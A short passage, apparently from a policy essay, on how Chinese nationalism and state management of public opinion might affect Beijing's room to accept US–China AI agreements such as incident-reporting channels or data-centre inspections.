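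All of this research concerns disputes over territory, military incidents and Japan, which have long histories and can bring crowds into the streets. AI gives nationalists less to rally around. Much of the competition takes place in laboratories and procurement offices, and Chinese censors can limit what people learn about it. If news reports can shift opinion as easily as the CISS experiment suggests, the party probably has considerable room to manage opinion on AI.

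Beijing would have less room to accept an agreement that looked like surrender. A channel for reporting AI incidents gives nationalists little to object to, because both countries use it on equal terms. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would be much more provocative, especially if Beijing let them in soon after new American chip restrictions. Weiss and Dafoe's results suggest that Chinese leaders could defend such inspections as part of China's rise, provided they had not already promised never to allow them.
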